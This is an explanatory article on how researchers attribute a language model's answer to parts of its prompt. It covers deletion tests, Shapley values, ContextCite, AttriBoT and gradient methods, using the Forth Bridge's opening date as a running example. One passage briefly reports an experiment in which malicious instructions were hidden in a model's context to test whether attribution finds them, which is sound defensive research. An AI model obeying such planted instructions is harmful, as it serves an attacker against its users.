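# Which input decided a model's answer, and why attribution methods disagree

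## What it means for an input to decide an answer

Input attribution is the attempt to find out which parts of a language model's input produced a given output. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, takes in a text called the prompt and writes a continuation. The prompt usually contains more than a question, such as passages that a search tool fetched, worked examples, remarks by the user, or stray cues that nobody meant as evidence. An attribution is a score or statement of how much each part mattered to the output. People want attributions to check an answer against its source, to catch instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or to debug a model that has misread a document. Researchers compute them in several ways, and the results often conflict. Sometimes one of the methods is wrong, but quite often the methods measure different relations that are all called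 "deciding the answer", so conflicting results can both be correct.

A user asks a model when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened, and adds, "I think it was 1890." A search tool has put two passages in the prompt, one from an encyclopaedia and one from a railway history, and both give the year as 1890. The model answers 1890, which it may also have learned in training because the bridge is famous. Which of these sources decided the answer?

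Asking whether an input decided an answer can mean at least four things: whether the answer would have been different without the input, whether the input would have been enough on its own, whether the model took the answer from it, or whether the input merely supports the answer. The encyclopaedia passage could easily support the date and be enough on its own to produce it, even if the model would have given the same date without the passage. The model may or may not have taken the date from it.

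### Tokens, probabilities and memory

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of text: a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a few digits. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products get very small, so researchers mostly work with the logarithm, the log-probability, and measure an input's effect as a drop in it:

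log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the input)

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests attributions by scoring the original answer again under the altered prompt, instead of letting the model write a new one. One analysis in the paper counts a sentence as relevant if leaving it out changes the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. Suppose deleting the encyclopaedia passage cuts the probability of "1890" from 0.96 to 0.48. The log-probability falls by about 0.69 and the passage just meets that threshold, but 1890 may still be the most likely answer.

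"The answer would have changed" can mean that the answer's probability would have shifted or that the model would have produced a different text. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds a third possibility, that the answer's meaning would have changed. In its example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A training document contributed to that answer if the model would have said "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have said "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim.

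Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Later tokens depend partly on this text, which can hide where a fact came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." An attribution method may find no source for the age, because the birth year is already in the response and stays there when the source passage is removed. If a chain of thought has copied 1890 from the encyclopaedia and the test leaves that reasoning in place, the test may likewise find no source for the final answer.

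A model's answer can also depend on parametric memory, the information it learned in training rather than from the prompt. This information is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so editing the prompt can't remove it. A passage that scores near zero in a deletion test may therefore be irrelevant, or it may repeat something the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) adapted four attribution methods to distinguish passages from a corpus the model had trained on from passages it had never seen. The best method classified 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

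### Needed, or enough

Under the "but for" test used in law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In the Forth Bridge example, no input passes this test. If we delete the encyclopaedia passage, the railway history still gives 1890, and if we delete the railway history, the encyclopaedia passage still does. Deleting the user's remark has no effect either. Even deleting all three at once may not change the answer, if the model remembers the date. The test is accurate about the effect of removing inputs, but it doesn't explain how the date got into the answer.

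Sufficiency turns the test around: keep one input, drop the rest, and see whether the answer comes back. Now every input may pass. A fair version has to subtract what the model manages with no passages at all, and Trinh and colleagues do this for both properties. They take the passages that an attribution method ranks highest and compute

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

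necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy with the top passages removed) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Trinh and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. For the model Qwen3-32B, they picked the top two passages with AttriBoT, a fast approximation to removing passages one at a time. Those two passages alone recovered 76% of the benefit of the full context, but removing them reduced that benefit by only 7%. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the passages mattered much more than someone who saw only the second. Trinh and colleagues say such gaps arise because the remaining passages can supply the same information.

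An answer can also depend on two passages together. If one passage said only that the bridge opened in the same year as some other event, and another dated that event, a model that had memorized neither date would need both passages to work out when the bridge opened.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Long before language models existed, philosophers knew that the but-for test can miss a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been missing.

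In overdetermination, several causes act together, and each is enough on its own to produce the effect, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both set a dry forest alight. In the Forth Bridge example, both passages may push the model towards 1890 at once, which would be overdetermination, or the model may copy the date from the encyclopaedia and use the railway history only when the encyclopaedia is absent. These cases differ in what happens between prompt and answer. Someone who deletes passages from the prompt and records only whether the answer changes cannot tell them apart, because in both cases the answer stays the same when one passage is removed.

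Halpern's remedy is to hold some of the facts at their actual values and then apply the but-for test. He describes the scene with five yes-or-no variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, and in fact it did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and cancel Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we cancel Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters, whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

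In general, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold. First, both the fact and the outcome must have occurred. Second, there must be some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, with these held at their actual values, changing the fact would have prevented the outcome. Third, the fact must include nothing unnecessary, so dropping a cigarette and sneezing is not the cause of a fire if dropping the cigarette alone meets the first two conditions. Halpern introduced the restriction to actual values in 2015. His earlier definitions with Judea Pearl also allowed suppositions about things that never happened, such as Billy not throwing.

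In the forest fire example, if either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire, the cause is the pair, and each alone is only part of it. But Halpern shows that this result depends on the choice of variables. If the description also includes variables that record how the fire started (lightning only, match only, or both), the lightning and the match each become a cause on their own. He considers this a merit, since anyone who includes the mechanism in the description presumably cares about it. Two careful researchers can therefore disagree about which input decided a model's answer because they described the model at different levels of detail.

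*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to software. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. Had her credit been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. The but-for test therefore identifies neither her gender nor her credit as a cause. Halpern's method holds fixed the fact that she failed no credit check, then varies her gender. She now gets the loan, so the method identifies her gender as the cause. SHAP, a common tool based on the Shapley value (an input's average effect when added, over all the orders in which inputs could be added), splits responsibility about evenly between her gender and her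 credit, even though the bank never used her credit score, much as a model might not use a passage in its prompt.

Applying the remedy to a language model would mean deleting the encyclopaedia passage while preserving the original run's state in the parts of the network that could have retrieved 1890 from elsewhere. This requires access to the model's internals, knowledge of which parts those are, and an exponentially growing search for the right facts to hold fixed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists every actual cause of an event and shows it to be practical for causal graphs of up to 15 nodes.

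Halpern's definition is also all-or-nothing. Urbaniak and colleagues mention an older graded measure, the degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. If the two passages and the user's remark would each be enough to produce the answer, and memory would not, then two of the three must be removed before the answer depends on the remaining one, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

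The definition is also not settled. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to basing definitions on intuitions about examples, which are often subjective. He derives his own from how causal statements are used to communicate and learn a causal model. Suzy's throw is a cause under his definition too. Halpern admits that he knows no way to prove that a definition is the right one and hopes only to show that his is useful.

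### How common redundancy is

Outside neural networks, an event rarely has several simultaneous causes that would each be enough to produce it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such redundancy is very common inside them. The n neurons in a layer all affect what comes next at the same time, and at least some of them are likely to have similar effects. Earlier studies had found redundancy in trained networks, even in how they handle grammatical agreement. Engineers can also prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance.

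Mueller then shows how a test can miss causes of this kind. Suppose two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum activation, so that the third is barely more active with both on than with one. Switching off either one alone changes little, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

The evidence is stronger for preemption than for overdetermination. Researchers have documented "backup" components in language models that take over when others fail. Mueller concedes that, when he wrote, nobody had yet demonstrated strict simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each one can be measured.

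He writes about parts of the network, and it would be a leap to apply his conclusions about neurons to passages in a prompt. More direct evidence for prompts comes from *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which studied questions about long documents with text and charts. When the needed fact appeared on more than one page, a standard keyword search returned both the page marked as correct and a copy among its top five results for half of the questions. The paper also found that benchmarks can lose questions whose fact appears more than once. One procedure masks regions of a page, keeps the region whose removal hurts the answer most, and discards ambiguous questions. It kept 78 of 115 questions whose fact had no copy on the page, but only 11 of 30 whose fact had one. The numbers are small, but a benchmark made this way will tend to make deletion methods look better than they are.

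When a model could have taken a claim from more than one source, deleting passages is a poor way to tell where the claim came from. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), removing one passage at a time separated claims by their origin with an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper says deletion "effectively answers a different question" because the model can produce the same value from its other sources or from memory, so removing a passage has little effect whichever source drove the claim.

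Mueller raises another difficulty, which is that dependence does not always pass along a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would have survived without the boulder too. The same can happen in a chain of thought. A passage can change the reasoning that a model writes, and the final answer can depend on that reasoning, even though the answer would have been the same without the passage.

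### Supporting an answer and explaining it

A source can support an answer without having helped produce it. Worledge and colleagues call a source corroborative if it contains, paraphrases or implies the claim. The same sources would therefore corroborate the same answer from any other model. A contributive source is one that affected this particular model's output. For training documents, Worledge and colleagues define contribution by comparison with a model trained without the document. For prompts, they suggest comparing the output with what the model would have produced without the source in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues study contributive attribution.

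Either relation can hold without the other. If the encyclopaedia also says that work on the bridge began in 1882, and the model misreads this and answers 1882, the passage contributed to an answer that nothing corroborates. The opposite case is harder to notice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, a model can write text entirely from memory that agrees with the document, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the document. A reader can therefore use a citation to the encyclopaedia after "1890" to check the date, but can't tell from it where the model got the date.

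In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also warn against grading explanations by human-provided labels, because these reflect what a model should have done. A benchmark that marks the encyclopaedia as the correct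 source would penalise a true report that the model had used the railway history.

They also think perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard, because explanations simplify and a determined critic can always find an input on which one fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Scoring parts of a prompt separately is particularly risky because it assumes that each part contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails when passages are redundant, since what the encyclopaedia adds depends on whether the railway history is also in the prompt. Even a fully faithful explanation must specify what it is explaining, because "no single passage was needed" and "the date came from the encyclopaedia" can both be true of the same answer.

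### Four families of method

Researchers use four main attribution methods. A deletion test removes or replaces part of the input, runs the model again, and measures the change in its answer; leave-one-out does this for one part at a time. A second method reads quantities from inside the model, such as attention weights (the share a layer gives one token when it updates another) or gradients. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in each token, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank input to the real one. A hint test adds a cue that points to a particular answer, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. The method that takes the least work is self-report, which means asking the model what its answer depended on.

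## Removing or replacing parts of the input

The simplest deletion test is leave-one-out, which removes one part of the prompt at a time, whether a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score part i by the drop in log-probability that its removal causes:

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

where R is the model's original response, Q is the question, and C is the context, meaning the passages and other material supplied with the question.

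If the model gives "1890" a probability of 0.90 with the full prompt and 0.30 without the encyclopaedia passage, the score is ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 = ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A score near zero means removing the passage made little difference, and a negative score means removing it made the answer more likely. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.009 to 0.003 also scores 1.10, although the model would hardly ever give that answer in either case.

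### Scoring the old answer or asking for a new one

To apply the formula, the tester gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original answer, and reads off the probability of each token in that answer. The model doesn't generate any text. This takes one pass through the network, and a second pass gives the same result apart from rounding errors. But it measures only the probability of the original answer. If "1890" falls to 0.30, the other 0.70 may have gone to 1882, to a refusal, or to "March 1890", which is the same answer in different words.

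Letting the model write a new answer shows what replaced the old one. It may also be the only option when token probabilities aren't available. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that these are easy to get from a model run locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The drawback is that models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. With the figures above, a tester who samples one answer from each prompt will see 1890 replaced by another answer only 63% of the time (0.90 × 0.70), and will see 1890 twice 27% of the time. With 100 runs of the altered prompt, the observed share of 1890s will usually fall within about five percentage points of the true 30%. Making the model always pick the most likely token would remove the randomness,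 but it would also hide any change that leaves the same answer most likely.

### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

Leave-one-out removes one part at a time from the full prompt, so it shows little about how parts work together. In the earlier example, two passages give the date only in combination. If the probability of "1890" is 0.90 with both passages and 0.10 with one or none, removing either passage lowers it by 0.80. The two drops add up to 1.60, twice the 0.80 that the passages contribute together.

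The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on game theory, averages each passage's effect over all the orders of adding them, so the values always add up to the total. In the example, whichever passage comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.80, so each gets 0.40. For n parts the formula is

Shapley(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those parts are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

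The Shapley formula uses v for every set of parts, and n parts form 2ⁿ sets. Six passages require 64 runs of the model, and twelve require 4,096. A context of 98 sentences would require about 3 × 10²⁹ runs, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets.

Two programs can compute exact Shapley values for the same prompt and still disagree if they represent an absent part of the input differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common choices: putting a fixed reference value in place of the absent part, drawing a replacement at random without regard to what remains, or drawing a random replacement that fits what remains. The two kinds of random replacement agree only when the parts are statistically independent, which sentences in a document rarely are.

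LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) avoids the exponential computation by approximating the model with a linear formula, called a surrogate. It removes random sets of features, records the output each time, and fits the formula to predict the output from which features were present. The formula's weights serve as the attribution scores. LIME counts samples more heavily when they resemble the original input, using a similarity measure that its designers chose by rule of thumb.

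Kernel SHAP, the best-known way of estimating the scores that SHAP reports, keeps the same procedure but sets the sample weights so that the fitted scores estimate Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the weight of a sample that keeps m out of d parts as

(d − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose m parts out of d) × m × (d − m) ]

When the input has six parts, a sample that keeps one or five of them gets six times the weight of a sample that keeps three. Nearly empty and nearly full prompts get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of a single part.

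LIME saves computation but loses some accuracy. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared how well several methods could find the few words that, on their own, would best preserve a text classifier's confidence. Each method was allowed the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. A search that tried random sets of words and kept the best one beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, though it had an advantage because it directly optimised the quantity being scored.

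### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted this approach to generated text in ContextCite. It splits the context into sentences and keeps or deletes each one by the equivalent of a coin toss. It then scores the original response against what is left, and repeats the process with fresh coin tosses, 32 times in the cheapest version. Finally it fits a linear surrogate:

predicted score of the response = b + the sum of wᵢ over the sentences present

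The attribution score of sentence i is wᵢ. It reflects the average effect of including that sentence across many contexts, each missing about half of the other sentences. It can therefore reveal the influence of a passage that leave-one-out misses when another passage repeats the same information.

The surrogate predicts the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the response, because a linear formula for p itself can produce impossible values. In the example with two passages that are both needed, the best linear fit to the four probabilities gives each passage a weight of 0.40 and predicts a probability of −0.10 when both are missing. A linear fit to the logit avoids this because any logit converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. It predicts 0.75 with both passages, 0.25 with one and 0.04 with none, where the true values are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10. These predictions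 are still wrong because a sum of separate contributions cannot express that the answer needs both passages at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that linear surrogates were often accurate for sentences but less accurate for single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more.

ContextCite needs fewer measurements than there are weights to estimate because it fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, this works because a model usually relies on only a few sources for any one statement. If k sentences out of d matter, the number of removals needed grows roughly with k × log d. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Attribution then takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the response, but the removals can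 run in parallel, and the same runs can be reused for every statement in the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on summarisation and question answering, and with 64 to 256 it could do better. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially when removals were few. Both tests measure only how well the scores predict the effects of further deletions, so they don't establish that the model took its answer from the high-scoring sentences.

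In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This case favours any deletion method, because nothing else in the prompt would have led the model to the attacker's answer.

### AttriBoT

Exact leave-one-out needs one pass for each part, plus one for the full prompt. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the context averages 41 sentences in ten paragraphs, so leaving out one sentence at a time takes an average of 42 passes. Liu and colleagues looked for ways to closely approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation.

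AttriBoT first avoids repeating work by storing and reusing the model's internal results. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the thirtieth sentence doesn't change the results for the first 29. Reusing them halves the computation in theory, and in practice it made the test about 1.6 times faster.

AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first, keep the two or so most important, and test single sentences only within those. For a typical HotpotQA question, this takes about 18 removals instead of 41, and the last eight use a much shorter prompt. The shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

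Using a small model to score the large model's response reduces computation most. The large model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family scores it with each part of the input removed. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, scores from an 8-billion-parameter version correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter version at 0.88. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse. A small model also may not have learned a fact that the large model learned in training, such as when the bridge opened. It would then rely on the passage more than the large model did, and its scores would overstate the passage's effect on the large model.

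Together, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and attributing a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used exact leave-one-out to find the sources whose scores were statistical outliers, then checked how highly each faster method ranked them. With Llama, AttriBoT was the most accurate method across a wide range of compute budgets. With another large model, Qwen 2.5, attention weights were competitive at one point in that range.

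Like leave-one-out, AttriBoT handles repeated information poorly, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the context before running it. This is easy when the duplicates are copies of the same paragraph, but much harder when an encyclopaedia and a railway history give the same date in different words.

### The sketching algorithm

Exact leave-one-out needs about twice as many runs for a prompt with twice as many parts. An algorithm from November 2026 removes this dependence on length if one assumption about the model holds. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) assigns each part of the context a value from 0 to 1. At 0, the part is fully present. At 1, no other token can attend to it, which has the same effect as deleting it while leaving the rest of the text in its original positions. In between, higher values weaken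 the part more.

The log-probability of the response is now a smooth function of the dials, so a Taylor series can approximate it. The series adds a constant, a term proportional to the dials, a term that depends on their squares and products, and so on. One ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, give the constant and the proportional term exactly for all parts at once. These two terms alone give the gradient's estimate of the deletion effect, which can be far off because deletion takes a part from fully present to fully absent.

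The term of degree r has nʳ coefficients, so the later terms have too many to compute directly. Leave-one-out needs only the few that involve a single part. To estimate these, the algorithm moves all the dials together in a random direction and records how the gradient changes, a measurement called a sketch. It combines sketches from several directions so that the effects of other parts cancel on average. If the estimate for a part looks too uncertain, the algorithm removes that part and measures the effect exactly.

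For an error of about ε, the number of calls grows as

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and n does not appear, although no prompt ever needs more than about n calls. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better, apart from a constant factor. Their guarantee requires the model to be "stable", meaning that the later terms of the series shrink fast enough however long the prompt is. Each call also costs more than an ordinary run, because it computes several terms of the series.

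Liaw and colleagues have so far tested the algorithm on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using twelve short passages, of which only the seventh said what colour a certain coating turns when heated. They measured the effect of the seventh passage exactly and used eight sketches to estimate the effects of the other eleven. Over 128 repetitions, the estimates varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch, and the first four terms of the series shrank as the theory requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that removing all twelve passages one by one might have been faster. The algorithm should save time when the input has thousands of parts, but nobody has yet reported a test at that scale. It would still estimate ordinary leave-one-out scores, which can miss the effect of repeated information.

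### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing or replacing part of an input may change the model's answer because information is missing. It may also change the answer because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model handles it badly. Every method so far relies on the assumption that missing information is the cause.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be in image recognition. Their model classified 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new model from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Much of the information needed to classify the photographs remained, but the original model could not use it because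 it had not been trained on such pictures.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an attribution method by removing the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, training a new model on the altered images, and measuring its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. The procedure was checked on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information, and the useless features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy soon dropped, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

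Hase and colleagues agree that unnatural inputs are a problem but reject this account of why. They argue that when a tester replaces some features and a particular trained model's output changes, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the change. Training on damaged inputs would have produced a different model, which would have responded differently.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs also depends on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. They imagine a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, someone replaces it with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. The classifier never saw a mask while learning this task, so its output for one depends largely on its initial weights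 and settings. Each importance score is the output for the real word minus the output for the mask, so two classifiers that had learned the same thing about every word could produce different explanations.

The size of the problem depends on the operator, the rule for what replaces the removed text. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to classify text, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random under five rules. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or blocked attention to the removed tokens. Deleting the tokens left accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than the best rule did, and replacing them with blank vectors left it up to 10.45 points lower.

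These tests removed scattered words, which left broken sentences. Removing a whole passage from a prompt usually leaves ordinary text, and many prompts contain only one passage anyway. The objection is therefore stronger against scores for single words than against scores for passages. It still applies when a removal leaves a pronoun with nothing to refer to, or an instruction about a missing document.

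### Retraining, fine-tuning and natural replacements

Retraining makes damaged inputs familiar, but it means testing a different model. Suppose the original model took 1890 from the encyclopaedia, and a new model, trained on prompts without the encyclopaedia, learned to take it from the railway history. Accuracy would not fall, and a tester might conclude that the encyclopaedia had never mattered. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that inputs can be redundant, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. If accuracy holds, either the removed inputs were uninformative or other inputs carried the same information. For such cases, Hooker and colleagues suggest removing progressively more inputs to see whether accuracy eventually drops.

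Retraining has other drawbacks. The shape of the removed region can give away the answer, as when the hole in a picture has the outline of a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the procedure persistently favours blurry attributions. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, which would be impractical with a large language model to explain why it answered 1890.

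Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to train the existing model a little further on randomly damaged inputs. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses damage that does not depend on any attribution method, so it can't leak that method's choices. The test then removes a random share of the features ranked highest, and never more than the model met during the extra training. To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to good attributions and measured whether the test ranked them in the right order. In one image experiment, where a correct ordering would give a correlation of −1, plain removal gave 0.81, close to the reverse of the right order, and F-Fidelity gave −0.60. On two text datasets, plain removal already recovered the order almost perfectly, so the extra training had little to improve.

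F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy, so it too examines a model other than the one in use. Hase and colleagues avoid this by including damaged inputs in training and then using the resulting model for the task itself. This made their classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text and an average of 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did the same with RoBERTa and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. Both approaches require preparing the model before it is put into use, so they can't help a user explain an answer from a model that a company has already released.

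Another remedy leaves the model alone and fills the hole with natural text. Shilpika and colleagues replace a token with everything that the model thinks could have stood in its place. Their score is

log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with the token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average of the response's probability with each possible substitute in place, giving more weight to substitutes that fit the rest of the prompt. If "Forth" were unknown, the average would include prompts about the Tay Bridge and other bridges that fit the surrounding words.

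This changes what the score measures. Suppose the rest of the prompt makes "Forth" 95% certain, and the response has a probability of 0.90 with "Forth" and 0.10 with anything else. The average is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, so the score is about 0.05. Replacing "Forth" with another bridge's name would have given a score of ln 9, or 2.20. The score of 0.05 means the word added little information to the rest of the prompt, even though the response depended heavily on it.

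Natural substitutes can also add information. If a tester replaces the encyclopaedia passage with one that dates the opening to 1883, the model has to choose between conflicting sources, which the original prompt didn't require. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, averaging over words suggested by a language model often lowered accuracy by more than ten points relative to the best rule, perhaps partly because the new words sometimes pointed to a different label. Every method of removing or replacing text has its own effect on the model, and changing the method can reverse the conclusion about the same passage.

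### What one deletion test establishes

Suppose again that removing the encyclopaedia passage lowers the probability of "1890" from 0.90 to 0.30. This shows that, for this model and this prompt, replacing the passage in this way made the answer a third as likely. The result is causal because the tester changed only the prompt. It holds whether or not the altered prompt looked natural, as Hase and colleagues point out.

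If cutting a passage that contains a date changes the model's answer, the date may not be the cause. The cut also shortens the prompt and moves the later text forward, and it may remove something else the model relied on, such as a heading or a mention of Scotland. A tester can check by cutting an irrelevant passage of the same length, or by removing only the sentence with the date. The result also doesn't show what would happen with a different wording of the question or a newer version of the model.

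A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have got the date from the railway history or from memory when the passage was missing. Removing both the passage and the railway history would test the first possibility, and removing the user's remark as well would show whether the model can give the date from memory. Neither test would show which source the model used when it had the full input.

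## Reading gradients and attention

A deletion test compares the run that produced the answer with runs on other prompts. Attention weights and simple gradients come from the original run, so they might seem better suited to finding the source the model used. They also take little computation, because the network already computes attention weights as it generates text, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every token. Both require access to the network's internals, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public.

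### What a gradient measures

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers often thousands long. The gradient of the output with respect to an embedding gives, for each number, the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. Researchers combine these rates into one score for the token. Adding up their absolute values measures how sensitive the output is to the token. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adding the products roughly estimates how far the output would fall if the whole embedding were set to zero.

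That estimate assumes the output would keep changing at the same rate as the input is reduced, which often isn't true. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input x. The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1 entirely because of x, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the output has saturated. Similarly, when a model gives "1890" a probability of 0.999, a small change to any passage will hardly move that probability.

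Redundant passages can also cause saturation. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the encyclopaedia passage and the railway history, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the output be x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. When both passages are present, the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so both gradients are zero. Both leave-one-out scores are also zero, because either passage alone keeps the output at 1.

### Integrated Gradients

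Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the gradient at many points between a blank input, called the baseline, and the real one. For input i, the Integrated Gradients score is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a series of steps, typically 20 to 300. In the example with the ceiling, both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so each passage gets a score of 0.5.

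The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This is completeness:

sum of IG(i) over all inputs = F(x) − F(x′)

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding up a function's slope along a path gives the function's total change, as long as the function has no sudden jumps.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it determines the output all along the path. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

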